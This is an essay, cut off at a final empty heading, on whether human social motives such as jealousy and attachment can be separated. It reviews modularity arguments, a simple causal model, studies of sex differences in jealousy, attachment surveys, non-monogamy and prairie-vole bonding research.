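# Whether human social motives can be separated, and some kept while others are removed

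## What it means for a social motive to be separable

A social motive is a lasting tendency to want or avoid something about other people, such as their company, their welfare or their approval. People usually want to keep some of these motives, such as compassion, and be rid of others, such as spite. Could an agent have compassion without spite, or attachment without jealousy? The question matters in practice. A therapist who treats a jealous husband hopes to reduce his jealousy without weakening his love for his wife, and some AI safety researchers propose to copy human social drives into artificial agents with the unwanted ones weakened or left out.

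A motive is separable from certain others if someone could weaken or remove it without changing the others. Otherwise it is entangled with them. Motives may be entangled because they share a cause, because one strengthens the other, or because one depends on something the other does. The definition depends heavily on what "could" means, which is the subject of most of what follows.

### The motives

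Affiliation is the motive to seek, keep and enjoy the company of others, and attachment is affiliation directed at one particular person. Compassion is concern at another's suffering and a wish to relieve it. Jealousy is the response to a rival who threatens a relationship one values, so it involves three people. Envy is pain at someone else having what one lacks, so it involves only two. Schadenfreude is pleasure at another's misfortune. Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone. This willingness distinguishes it from ordinary competition, in which the other person's loss is a by-product of one's own gain.

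All of these motives can occur in one office. Anna and Beth are colleagues who have lunch together most days. Anna looks forward to these lunches, which is affiliation, and she wants Beth's company in particular, which is also attachment. When Clare joins the firm and starts taking Beth out to lunch, Anna is jealous. Clare then gets a promotion Anna had applied for. Anna envies her, and would have envied her just as much if Beth had worked elsewhere. When Clare's first presentation goes badly, Anna enjoys it (schadenfreude). Anna then turns down a bonus on a joint project because Clare would have received a share. This is spite, because Anna gives up money to make Clare worse off. A month later Clare's father falls ill, and Anna feels for her and takes over her shifts.

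Someone who wanted to improve Anna would have to choose which motive to remove first. If she stopped caring about Beth, her jealousy would presumably stop too, but she would no longer have a reason for the lunches. Her envy would remain. It is harder to guess whether she could lose her spite and keep her compassion, because both are responses to how Clare is faring.

In everyday speech, people don't keep to these definitions. The neuroscientists Ramachandran and Jalal (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Envy and Jealousy*, note that Americans use "envy" and "jealousy" interchangeably, while the British more often keep "jealousy" for sexual contexts. They themselves use "jealousy" for a feeling that includes a wish to take away the other person's advantage, and "envy" for a milder feeling that spurs people to get something similar for themselves. By their definition, a wish to strip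 Clare of her promotion would count as jealousy even if Beth were not involved. A report that "jealousy" and "envy" can be separated therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers measured under each name.

A single psychological term may cover several states with different causes. The philosopher Eronen (2024) gives the example of "impaired concentration" in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*. Patients who report it may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. A questionnaire that combines all three into one score doesn't measure a single cause. Envy could well be similar, since wanting what someone has is different from wanting them to lose it. If these two wishes also have different causes, the question of whether envy is separable from other motives has no single answer.

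### Five claims behind the word "modular"

Psychologists and philosophers usually discuss separability under the heading of modularity, the idea that the mind consists of distinct parts. People who call a motive modular may be making any of five claims:

1. Separate machinery: the motive has brain circuitry of its own.
2. Specialised function: the motive has a particular job, and its workings suit that job.
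3. Independent variation: people, or their genes, can differ in this motive without differing in the others.
4. Selective change: someone could alter this motive alone.
5. Dispensability: the person or agent would still function without it.

A motive can satisfy some of these and fail others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

To say that a social motive has separate machinery is to make a claim about anatomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as strongly localised when it runs on fairly circumscribed circuitry that does nothing else. Colour vision and motion detection are possible examples. But many brain areas that seemed specialised turn out to have other functions. The area of cortex that researchers once thought was reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, known for its role in speech, is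 also involved in recognising actions.

Brain scans and brain injuries can provide better evidence that two motives are separate than that they are entangled. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban, the anthropologist and psychologist behind the looser modern notion of a module, point out that if two tasks activate different regions, this is fairly persuasive evidence of two systems. If both tasks activate the same region, there may still be two systems too close together for the scanner to distinguish. They compare the brain to the inside of a stereo, where each wire has its own job but the wires cross, so cutting out a three-inch square would disable several functions at once. If jealousy and attachment overlapped on a brain scan, that would therefore be poor evidence that they are entangled.

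Claims about function can be strict or loose. The strict version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example, since two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Jealousy would be encapsulated in this sense if proof of a partner's fidelity made no difference to it. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning and the forming of beliefs were not. A motive that depends on beliefs about who is spending time with whom would probably not count as a module by his criteria.

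Barrett and Kurzban define a module as a mechanism that natural selection has specialised for some function and that consequently accepts only certain kinds of input, rather than by a checklist of properties. They mention jealousy among the systems other researchers have proposed as modules, and defend that proposal against an experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues. DeSteno's team found that people's judgements about jealousy changed when they had to keep a string of digits in mind, and argued that an evolved module should run regardless. Barrett and Kurzban reply that remembering the digits and making the judgements may compete for a shared resource. Similarly, people counting the passes in a ball game often miss someone in a gorilla suit walking through it, but nobody concludes from this that vision lacks specialised machinery.

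The reply seems right, but the loose claim implies little about separability, because two mechanisms can have different jobs and still share parts. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends modules throughout the mind, explicitly allows this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once modules need not be encapsulated, the hypothesis that the mind has modules also becomes less able to explain why one capacity can fail while another survives. The evidence that a motive has a specialised function is a good fit between what triggers it, what it leads people to do, and some problem that their ancestors repeatedly faced. Such evidence may establish what jealousy is for without showing what else would change if jealousy were removed.

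Independent variation is the claim that matters to breeders and geneticists, and biologists who explain traits one at a time have long worried about it. Lewontin (1978) explains in *Adaptation* that to argue that a trait is the best solution to some problem, one has to consider the trait and the problem in isolation, all other things being equal, which they often are not. A zebra with longer leg bones may run faster, but its bones may also break more easily and take more resources to grow. A single gene can also have several unrelated effects (pleiotropy). For example, selection for an enzyme that turns a poison into an insoluble pigment will also change the animal's colour, even though the colour does not benefit the animal. Parts of the body also grow at linked rates, so among the apes a larger body comes with a proportionately smaller brain.

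Even so, selection needs what Lewontin called quasi-independence. A trait is quasi-independent if at least some of the many ways it could change would leave the rest of the organism roughly as it was. This is a much weaker condition than having a separate set of genes, but some traits still fail it. The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example of having two lungs. A mutation is unlikely to change that number alone, because lung development depends on the mechanisms that make the whole body symmetrical. They suspect the same is true of parts of the brain, whose sizes seem to be linked by the way neurons form.

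The evidence here comes from correlations between people, comparisons of twins, and breeding experiments that test whether selecting for one trait shifts another. It covers only existing variation and the kinds of change that inheritance can produce. Barrett and Kurzban remark that the genes for building arms and legs overlap heavily. A surgeon can still operate on an arm without altering the legs, so traits that share genes may be separable by means other than inheritance.

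Removing one social motive while keeping another requires an intervention that changes only the first. Woodward's theory of causation gives a careful account of what this involves. In Eronen's summary, X causes Y if and only if Y, or the probability of its various values, would change under some intervention on X, where the change in Y is due only to the change in X. On this account, jealousy is separable from attachment if some intervention lowers jealousy without changing attachment.

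Psychologists rarely have interventions that change only one variable. Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Psychological variables are also hard to measure, which makes it difficult to tell which ones changed. In addition, most of the findings hold for populations, and causal relations within an individual do not follow from them. Suppose a course of therapy reduces jealousy, and the couples also report feeling less attached. Attachment may have depended on the jealousy, or the therapist may have encouraged independence, which lowered both. Either explanation fits the result, so a failure to change one motive alone may reflect only an imprecise method. Reducing jealousy without reducing attachment would be more informative,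 provided that the measure of attachment was sensitive enough to detect a fall.

An instruction to change a motive is sometimes ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Lowering total cholesterol to a given level can therefore have quite different effects, depending on the resulting mixture. "Make the agent less hostile" may be ambiguous in the same way, if hostility covers both spite and anger on behalf of someone who has been wronged.

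Finally, does the person, animal or agent still function well without the motive? A designer could remove a motive without disturbing the others and later discover that it had been useful. Finding out requires following the altered subject for some time, in conditions where the missing motive would have made a difference. A short test in a calm setting provides little evidence.

The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each part are strong and those between the parts are weak but not negligible. Over a short period, each part behaves almost as though it were alone, but over a long period the weak links add up, and each part comes to depend on the overall state of the others. If minds are like this, the separability of social motives is a matter of degree and depends on the length of time considered.

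### What a dissociation shows

Some of the best evidence about the parts of the mind comes from people who have lost one. In a single dissociation, a patient loses one function and keeps another. Some people can no longer recognise faces, and others can no longer see motion, though their minds are otherwise normal. This suggests, but does not prove, that the lost function had its own machinery.

A single case in which one motive is lost and another spared does not show that the two have separate machinery, because the lost motive may just have been the more demanding one. Suppose that jealousy and affection both draw on a general capacity for keeping track of people, and that jealousy needs 80 per cent of it, because it involves three people, while affection needs 30 per cent. An injury that halves the capacity will then abolish jealousy and spare affection, even though they have no separate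 machinery. Ramachandran and Jalal conjecture that a patient with frontal damage might still be capable of fear, lust and aggression but not of envy or romantic love. Even if such patients exist, the same explanation could apply, since Ramachandran and Jalal themselves regard envy and romantic love as socially more complex.

In a double dissociation, one patient loses the first function and keeps the second, while another patient loses the second and keeps the first. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both cases, since each function would have to be harder than the other. Barrett and Kurzban regard a double dissociation as strong evidence for distinct systems.

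The shortage of brain injuries that remove one higher mental function and spare the rest is weak evidence that these functions are entangled. A desktop computer's motherboard is modular by design, but hitting it with a hammer won't neatly remove one function. Injuries also vary from patient to patient, brains differ in their layout, and some systems are easier to damage than others. The shortage does mean that the positive evidence for separability is thin. For instance, some researchers have proposed a dedicated mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deficits in that ability appear to come along with other social impairments.

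A clean double dissociation shows that each function relies on something the other can do without. The two functions may still rely on some of the same things, and the patients may still do poorly in life. Damage to an adult brain also does not show what would have happened if the function had been missing from birth, because other abilities might have needed it to develop.

### An example with attachment and jealousy

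A small model makes the difference between these claims easier to see. Let V be the value a person places on a relationship and T the threat from a rival. Let attachment A and jealousy J be

A = a × V

J = b × V × T

where a and b are gains, that is, fixed numbers that set how strongly each motive responds. Nobody supposes that the real quantities obey such tidy equations, but the form is plausible: people are not jealous over relationships they do not value, or when there is no rival in sight.

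Suppose first that people differ only in V, and that everyone has a = 2, b = 1 and T = 3. People with V equal to 1, 2 and 3 have attachments of 2, 4 and 6 and jealousies of 3, 6 and 9. Jealousy is always one and a half times attachment, so the two are perfectly correlated. A psychologist who had only these data might well conclude that they were a single trait. We can test that conclusion by making various changes to the person with V = 2.

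| Change | Attachment | Jealousy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| b set to zero | 4 | 0 |
| T set to zero | 4 | 0 |
| V halved | 2 | 3 |
| V set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| a set to zero | 0 | 6 |

Setting b to zero removes jealousy and leaves attachment whole, but setting V to zero removes both, because both depend on it. This difference can't be inferred from the perfect correlation between the two motives. A shared cause makes two motives inseparable only for someone who has no other way to change them.

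A weak correlation would have been no better a guide. Suppose that T also varies between people, independently of V and three times as widely on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between the logarithms of A and J is then 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. Halving V would still halve both motives, although most researchers would take so low a correlation to mean that the motives were largely distinct.

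This point applies beyond jealousy. Scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists long explained this with one general factor. Eronen describes a rival theory in which many separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. This theory seems to fit the data at least as well. He concludes that factor analysis, the usual statistical method for finding what lies behind a set of correlations, is a poor guide to causes.

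Two rows of the table look alike but describe different cases. When T is zero, the person shows no jealousy because there is no rival, and the jealousy will return when one appears, whereas when b is zero, a rival will not make the person jealous. We therefore can't conclude that an agent lacks jealousy if it has never met a rival.

The rows for b and a together form a double dissociation. One patient has attachment without jealousy, and the other has jealousy without attachment, meaning that he no longer seeks his partner's company but still minds losing her. Both patterns occur in a model where the two motives share V, so a double dissociation can occur even when two motives have an important cause in common.

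Breeding gives a different result again. If the animals in a population differ only in V, a breeder who selects the least jealous animals will also be selecting the least attached. If some of them also differ in b, the breeder might be able to lower jealousy without lowering attachment. The wiring is the same in both populations, but the variation available to select from is different, so a failed breeding experiment cannot show that no other method would work.

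All of this assumes that something in the brain, or in an artificial agent, corresponds to b, which has to be tested empirically and can't be derived from the algebra. Several social emotions might depend on one variable like V, and some of them may have no separate gain to adjust.

The model also leaves out time. Suppose jealousy leads people to take steps to keep their partners, and that without it V falls by 1 per cent for every month that a rival is present. Setting b to zero still leaves attachment whole on the first day, but after five years with a rival present, about 55 per cent remains (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). Researchers who stopped measuring after one month would find 99 per cent of the attachment intact.

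## Jealousy and the attachment it protects

In the model of attachment and jealousy, jealousy has its own gain, b, but it may not have one in real people. Evolutionary psychologists make the best-known argument that people have something like it. They claim that natural selection produced a mechanism specialised for detecting and countering infidelity. Their critics have mostly attacked one of the theory's predictions, that men and women are jealous of different things.

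### A mechanism specialised for infidelity

*Sex Differences in Jealousy* (Buss, Larsen and colleagues, 1992) starts from the fact that a woman can be certain her child is her own and a man cannot. If his partner conceives by another man, he loses a chance to reproduce and may spend years supporting a rival's child. A woman with an unfaithful partner risks losing his time and resources to someone else. Buss and colleagues therefore predicted that men would be more sensitive to signs that a partner was having sex with someone else, and women to signs that a partner was falling in love, which would have been a good warning that he might leave. They expected both sexes to dislike both kinds of infidelity and to differ only in which they disliked more.

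In the proposed mechanism, these signs trigger distress, bodily arousal and behaviour that counters the threat. Some of this behaviour is hostile, such as threatening a rival or undermining a partner's self-esteem, but it also includes taking the partner to a nice restaurant. For *Women's Romantic Jealousy Predicts Risky Appearance Enhancement Effort* (2023), Arnocky, MacKinnon and colleagues surveyed 189 women at a Canadian university. Women who were more jealous viewed cosmetic surgery more favourably, planned to spend a larger share of their income on their appearance, and were more willing to take a diet pill known to cause heart problems. Jealousy and envy were correlated, but these links held after the researchers controlled for envy. A single survey can't show that jealousy caused any of this, but if it did, removing jealousy would also remove some of the effort people put into keeping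 their partners.

Buss and colleagues tested for the sex difference by asking 202 students to imagine that a partner had become interested in someone else, and to choose which would upset them more, passionate sex with that person or a deep emotional attachment. Sixty per cent of the men chose sex, compared with 17 per cent of the women. The researchers then used electrodes to measure the responses of 55 students as they imagined each infidelity in turn. Men's skin conductance rose more at the thought of sex, and women's at the thought of emotional attachment. Men's pulse rates also rose more at the thought of sex, but women's did not differ between the two. The results for frowning were not statistically significant.

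A third study, of 309 students, repeated the forced choice and found a smaller gap (49 per cent of men and 19 per cent of women chose sexual infidelity). Among men, 55 per cent of those who had been in a committed sexual relationship chose it, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not. Such experience made no significant difference to women's answers. Buss and colleagues suggest that experience may be needed to activate the mechanism in men, but leave open why this should be true only of men.

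A forced choice shows which infidelity someone minds more, but not how much they mind either. A man who would rate his jealousy at 7 for sexual infidelity and 6 for emotional infidelity gives the same answer as a man who would rate them at 2 and 1. A man almost free of jealousy could therefore look typical in these studies.

### Does the sex difference depend on the question?

In *Evolutionary Origins of Sex Differences in Jealousy?* (1996), the psychologists David DeSteno and Peter Salovey proposed that people choose as more upsetting whichever infidelity they think implies the other. Suppose a woman believes that men often have sex without love but rarely fall in love without having sex. If she learns that her partner is in love with someone else, she will assume that he is also having sex with that person, so the love is worse news than sex alone. In DeSteno and Salovey's data, such beliefs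 fully accounted for the difference between men's and women's choices. Buss and other colleagues later reworded the scenarios to rule out the second infidelity, and the sex difference remained, though it was often weaker.

DeSteno, Bartlett and colleagues (2002), in a second paper called *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, asked 111 students both to make the forced choice and to rate their feelings about each infidelity separately. The forced choice produced the usual sex difference, but the ratings did not. On a seven-point scale of jealous feelings, both sexes rated sexual infidelity higher on average. Men averaged 5.82 for sexual infidelity and 5.38 for emotional infidelity, and women averaged 6.02 and 5.81. The gap was larger for men on this scale, but not reliably, and on the other two scales the gaps for men and women were almost equal.

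DeSteno and colleagues also used the forced choice in the remembered-digits experiment described earlier. They expected the digits to disrupt careful reasoning about what one infidelity implies. Some of the 121 students had ten seconds to answer each question while remembering seven digits, and the rest answered at their own pace.

| Percentage choosing sexual infidelity as worse | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
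| Buss and colleagues, first study | 60 | 17 |
| Buss and colleagues, third study | 49 | 19 |
| DeSteno and colleagues, first study | 54 | 34 |
| DeSteno and colleagues, second study, no digits | 96 | 36 |
| DeSteno and colleagues, second study, with digits | 92 | 65 |

Under load, most women chose sexual infidelity, as men did. DeSteno and colleagues went too far in concluding that the sex difference was an artefact of deliberate reasoning. Schützwohl (2007), in *The crux of cognitive load*, reanalysed the figures and found that the difference had shrunk but not vanished, since 35 per cent of the women under load still chose emotional infidelity, against 8 per cent of the men (p = 0.013). He also noticed that sexual infidelity was always the first option on the screen, and that this question was much longer than the others. Students hurrying to get back to the digits might have picked whichever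 option came first.

The men's answers are also puzzling. When they had no digits to remember, 96 per cent chose sexual infidelity, but only 54 per cent had done so in the first study at the same university. DeSteno and colleagues suggest that answering several questions in a row acted as a mild load. But it would be odd for a mild load to change men's answers so much and women's hardly at all, when the heavier load did the reverse.

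Schützwohl ran his own version with 308 students in Germany, varying the order of the options. All the students had the ten-second limit, but one group also had to remember digits and another had to remember words about relationships. The sex difference appeared in the group with only the time limit and in the group remembering words, and was weaker in the group remembering digits. Only the students remembering digits chose sexual infidelity more often when it came first. This supports his explanation, although he had to exclude 51 students who ran out of time, 45 of them from the two memory groups, and slow responders may differ from fast ones.

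Schützwohl also denies that an evolved mechanism has to be automatic. It might need input from deliberate thought, such as imagining the partner with someone else, and memorising digits could block that input. Barrett and others had made a similar argument, and DeSteno, Bartlett and Salovey answered it in *Constraining accommodative homunculi in evolutionary explorations of jealousy*. But if a mechanism may depend on any amount of deliberate thought, it is much harder to say what result would count against it.

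### Evidence beyond the forced choice

The broadest challenge came from *A Review of Sex Differences in Sexual Jealousy* (Harris, 2003), which combined 32 samples that had used the forced choice. Men's odds of choosing sexual infidelity were about 2.7 times women's (log-odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.19). The ratio was about 3.3 in student samples and 2 in older ones. American men differed from European men by nearly as much as men differed from women overall, and from Chinese men by more. Harris asks why anyone should treat the difference between the sexes as innate and the differences between countries as cultural.

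This argument is weaker than it looks, because average height also varies about as much between countries as between the sexes, and the sex difference in height is still biological. Comparing men and women within the same country is more relevant. Harris did not find that the sex difference varied significantly by region, though she had few samples from outside the United States.

Her other evidence is more troubling for the theory. In her own experiments, men were more aroused by imagining sex than by imagining emotional intimacy even without infidelity in the scene, so their arousal may have had little to do with jealousy. People's forced choices also did not predict how they said they had reacted when a partner was actually unfaithful, and studies of actual infidelity had not found the expected sex difference. Two later studies did find it. *Sex differences in jealousy in response to actual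 infidelity* (2006) reports that men felt more jealousy about the sexual side of a real affair and women about the emotional side, in both a student sample and a non-student sample recruited online.

Far more men than women kill from jealousy, as supporters of the theory had also pointed out, but men commit most killings of every kind. Of 58 jealousy killings in Detroit in 1972, male jealousy led to 47. Men were responsible for 81 per cent of the jealousy killings there and 82 per cent of all homicides, so jealousy was no more characteristic of male killers than of female ones. Harris adds that 18 of the 58 cases showed no sign of a third person, real or suspected, and that in some of these the victim was trying to leave. Those 18 were not cases of jealousy as defined here, because the definition requires a rival.

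Sagarin, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *A Reproductive Threat-Based Model of Evolved Sex Differences in Jealousy*, report that the sex difference disappears among gay men and lesbians, and also among heterosexuals who imagine their partner with someone of the partner's own sex. The second finding fits an evolutionary explanation, since no child could come of such an affair. It also fits the view that people reason about what an affair implies, because they may hold different beliefs about same-sex affairs. Buss (2018), in *Sexual and Emotional Infidelity*, called the sex difference robust and replicable. That is fair for the forced choice with heterosexual participants, but the cause of the difference is still in dispute.

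How much of this bears on separability? The threat T in the earlier model can be divided into signs of sex, S, and signs of love, E, each with its own weight:

J = b × V × (s × S + e × E)

Buss and his critics disagree about whether the ratio of s to e is higher in men, and why. Resolving this would not establish whether someone could lower b without changing attachment. Men and women might share an identical, highly specialised jealousy mechanism, or they might differ in s and e for evolutionary reasons even though their jealousy depended on the same mechanisms as their attachment.

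### Jealousy as part of attachment

Attachment theory offers a rival account of jealousy. Infants learn in roughly their first 18 months whether they can rely on their caregivers for comfort, and according to the theory they carry these expectations into adult relationships. Jealousy is then the attachment system's response when a third person threatens the bond. This explains why siblings are jealous over a parent, and friends over a friend, even though paternity is not involved.

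The two accounts are compatible, since selection could have added special sensitivities to an older attachment system. But if jealousy were only attachment responding to a threat, it would have no gain of its own, and the equation would be J = a × V × T. Changing a would then alter both motives. Attachment without jealousy would require keeping T at zero, by removing either the rivals or the perception that they are a threat.

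Two recent surveys measured jealousy alongside several aspects of attachment. *Adult Attachment and Personality as Predictors of Jealousy in Romantic Relationships* (Richter, Schlegel and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 847 adults in Germany and Switzerland. *What Is the Link of Closeness and Jealousy in Romantic Relationships?* (Fernández, Barbato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 265 people with partners in Chile and Spain. The second survey's jealousy scale covered online life, with items such as looking over a partner's shoulder while he or she is texting, but its scores correlate at 0.86 with those of a general scale.

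| Correlation with jealousy | Richter and colleagues | Fernández and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious attachment (fear of abandonment) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Avoidant attachment | | 0.18 |
| Willingness to depend on others | −0.36 | |
| Comfort with closeness | −0.20 | |
| Overlap between self and partner | | 0.36 |
| Passion | | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Intimacy | | −0.13 |
| Commitment | | −0.17 |
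| Feeling loved | | −0.24 |

Jealousy correlates most strongly and consistently with anxious attachment. The correlation is 0.43, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the differences in jealousy between people. The anxious attachment scale measures fear of being abandoned, not how attached someone is. People with more of this fear perceive more threats, which in the model means a higher T. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether people who value their partners more are more jealous.

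Whether jealousy rises with attachment seems to depend on what one means by attachment. Fernández and colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best represented their relationship. People who chose more overlap were more jealous, but those who reported more intimacy or commitment were slightly less jealous. The circles and the intimacy scale are both supposed to measure closeness, yet the correlation between them was only 0.01.

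Fernández and colleagues interpret the negative correlation between jealousy and feeling loved as a sign that reassurance reduces jealousy. This is plausible, but people may also become less affectionate toward a jealous partner who keeps checking their phone. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

Securely attached people trust their partners, expect to be less jealous in hypothetical situations, and seem to do less checking. But they can still become jealous. Richter and colleagues describe a two-stage model in which people first judge whether someone is a rival and then react. Secure people are slow to see a rival, but the model predicts a strong reaction once they do. In one study where people recalled real episodes, secure people's jealousy was as intense as anyone else's, though it more often brought the couple closer together. In the model, their perceived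 threat (T) is usually near zero, but the strength of their reaction to threat (b) is intact, so their relationships don't show what would happen if jealousy were gone.

### What twins can and cannot show

Twin studies can estimate how much of the variation in jealousy is genetic. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in jealousy, genes are probably part of the reason. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations. If jealousy correlated at 0.40 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, the estimate would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

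The figure could be the same whether the genes affected V, and with it attachment, or only b. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure both motives in both twins and test whether one twin's jealousy predicts the other's attachment better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. If it does, some of the same genes probably influence both motives. If it does not, and each motive is heritable, their genetic influences are largely separate.

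Heritability also doesn't show whether jealousy evolved. It measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, so a mechanism that everyone has in the same form would have no heritability. High heritability wouldn't mean that jealousy is hard to change, either, since short sight is highly heritable and glasses correct it.

### Relationships with more than two people

People in consensually non-monogamous relationships, who agree with their partners that each may have other partners, are an obvious group in which to look for attachment without jealousy. Often there actually is a third person, so jealousy has had ample opportunity to appear. Hamilton, Morrison and Gioia (2024), in *Jealousy*, cite evidence that such relationships can be at least as satisfying as monogamous ones. If the people in them feel little jealousy, this looks like good evidence that love can exist without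 it.

Many non-monogamous people do feel jealousy, however. Hamilton and colleagues interviewed five non-monogamous and six monogamous women about it. Both groups described the bodily sensations and emotions of jealousy and how they managed it, and their relationships affected how they made sense of it. Because the researchers accepted only women who had experienced jealousy, the interviews can't show how common it is, but they show that several years of non-monogamy don't always end it. Harris mentions an older study of couples who had agreed to sexually open marriages, in which wives were more bothered than husbands by the thought of their spouse having sex with someone else.

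Some non-monogamous people also report compersion, which is pleasure in a partner's other relationship. Compersion is more informative about separability than a low jealousy score, because someone who feels nothing when a partner falls for somebody else may have lost interest in the partner, while someone who is pleased for the partner evidently still cares. But compersion doesn't prove that b is zero. People can be pleased and jealous at once, and those who are only pleased may be confident that the other relationship doesn't threaten theirs. In monogamy, a rival is someone who might replace you. If both partners are sure that nobody will be replaced, T can be close to zero even when a third person lives with them.

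Self-selection makes the satisfaction figures hard to interpret. People who are rarely jealous are presumably more likely to try non-monogamy, and couples for whom it goes badly give it up or separate. According to Hamilton and colleagues, about 4 to 5 per cent of Americans are currently non-monogamous and up to 20 per cent have tried it. If the 20 per cent figure is right, at least three quarters of those who have tried it are not doing it now. They may have stopped for many reasons, such as meeting someone who wanted monogamy, but a survey of current practitioners will miss everyone whose attachment did not survive.

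Suppose 100 equally attached couples open their relationships, and attachment collapses in 40 of them, who then break up. A researcher who surveys the remaining 60 will find them as attached as ever. Monogamous couples break up too, so the comparison group has a similar bias, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. A better study would measure jealousy and attachment before couples open their relationships and follow all of them afterwards, including those who break up.

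Selection also affects the surveys of jealousy. Richter and colleagues excluded polyamorous people (those with several loving relationships at once), who might well include many of the people with high attachment and low jealousy. This was reasonable in a study of conventional couples, but it means the correlations in the table omit some of the most relevant cases.

If some non-monogamous people are strongly attached to a partner and feel little jealousy in the presence of that partner's other partner, attachment and jealousy do not have to vary together, at least in them. It doesn't follow that a jealous person could become like them.

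### Jealous delusions

Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease become convinced, without good reason, that a faithful spouse is having an affair, and the conviction can fade when a doctor reduces or withdraws the drug. This seems at first to show that jealousy is separable, since a drug can start and stop it while the marriage stays the same.

However, the drug may have changed only a belief. Anyone who was certain that their spouse was having an affair would probably be jealous, so a false belief and a normal capacity for jealousy are enough to explain the patient's feelings. In the model, this would mean that the drug raised T and left b unchanged. Alternatively, the drug may increase b, making the patient more easily jealous, so that he starts looking for evidence and misinterprets what he finds. If he also developed other false beliefs, for instance that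 neighbours were stealing from him, that would suggest a general problem with beliefs. If he instead became more upset by harmless events that he interpreted correctly, such as his wife having coffee with a colleague, a change in the motive would be more likely.

A man who accuses his wife every evening might become more dependent on her or less fond of her, so a researcher would need to measure his attachment on and off the drug. Harris also warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary jealousy from pathological cases, because extreme cases can have causes of their own. Her analogy is dwarfism, some forms of which are more common in males even though men are on average taller than women.

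### Would it still be love?

A different objection to the idea of attachment without jealousy is that no experiment could find it, because a disposition to jealousy is part of what love is. If a woman would not mind at all if her husband left her for someone else, we might say that she didn't love him. On this view, a person who lost the disposition to jealousy would have lost love too, however warmly she behaved.

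The objection treats losing her husband and losing him to a rival as the same thing. It is hard to see how someone could be attached to a person and not mind losing them, but we don't normally call it jealousy to mind losing a loved one to illness or a job overseas. Buss and colleagues define jealousy as a response to a threat to a valued relationship or position, without mentioning a rival. By that definition, fear of losing someone to a job overseas would count, and attachment without jealousy would be close to a contradiction. If jealousy requires a rival, as it does here, a person could lack it and still dread being left.

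This also suggests what to measure. Suppose a man's wife starts spending three evenings a week away from home, either because of a new job or because of a new friend she finds attractive. The risk to the marriage has to be the same in both cases, and he has to know it. If he misses her equally in both and the friend upsets him no more than the job does, he has attachment and no jealousy. If the friend upsets him more, the difference is his jealousy. A treatment that reduced this difference while he still missed her just as much would have separated jealousy from attachment.

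Most parents are glad when their child becomes fond of a grandparent or a teacher, and nobody concludes that they don't love the child. This is a difficulty for the view that love requires minding more when the loved person makes a friend. Romantic love may be different because many couples want it to be exclusive. But then an unjealous husband lacks a desire for exclusivity, and whether to reserve the word "love" for people who have that desire is a question about the word. He may still seek his wife's company, enjoy it, and miss her when she is away.

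## Affiliation: what breeding, gene and hormone studies separate

Animals make it easier to study whether attachment can exist without exclusivity, because researchers can alter an animal's genes or hormones and see what else changes. These studies often use the prairie vole, a mouse-sized rodent from the American Midwest. According to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* (2017), fewer than 5 per cent of mammal species, including the prairie vole, are socially monogamous. Partners share a nest and the care of their pups, and they attack strangers.

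*Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (2024) describes four signs of a pair bond in voles: they prefer their partner's company, attack strangers, mate mostly (but not only) with their partner, and become distressed when separated. The first and last look like attachment, and the other two look more like exclusivity.

Attacking strangers isn't quite jealousy, however. In the pair-bonding experiments below, the stranger is the opposite sex from the vole being tested, so a vole that attacks it is rejecting a possible new mate, which is closer to fidelity. Mate-guarding, in which an animal keeps rivals away from its partner, is a closer parallel to jealousy. Wild prairie voles also do this, but these experiments didn't test it.

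### The partner-preference test

The standard way to measure a vole's attachment is the partner-preference test:

1. Researchers house a vole with an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex for a set period, anywhere from six hours to a week.
2. They put this partner in one part of an arena and a stranger, also of the opposite sex, in another. Tethers or barriers keep the two apart.
3. They let the vole being tested move freely between them for a few hours.
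4. They measure how long it spends side by side with each.

They can then turn the times into a score between −1 (all contact was with the stranger) and 1 (all contact was with the partner). If P is the time with the partner and S the time with the stranger, a simple formula is

preference = (P − S) / (P + S)

This score can rise even if the vole becomes no fonder of its partner. Suppose a vole spends 60 minutes with its partner and 60 with the stranger, which gives a score of 0. A drug then makes it wary of strangers, and it still spends 60 minutes with its partner but only 10 with the stranger. Its score is now 50/70, or about 0.71. *Selectivity and Sociality* (2022) points out that a preference for familiar animals may come from liking them or from avoiding and attacking unfamiliar ones, and that these are hard to tell apart without separate tests. The times P and S are therefore more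 useful than the score for judging whether attachment and exclusivity are separable.

### Signals for bonding and signals for rejection

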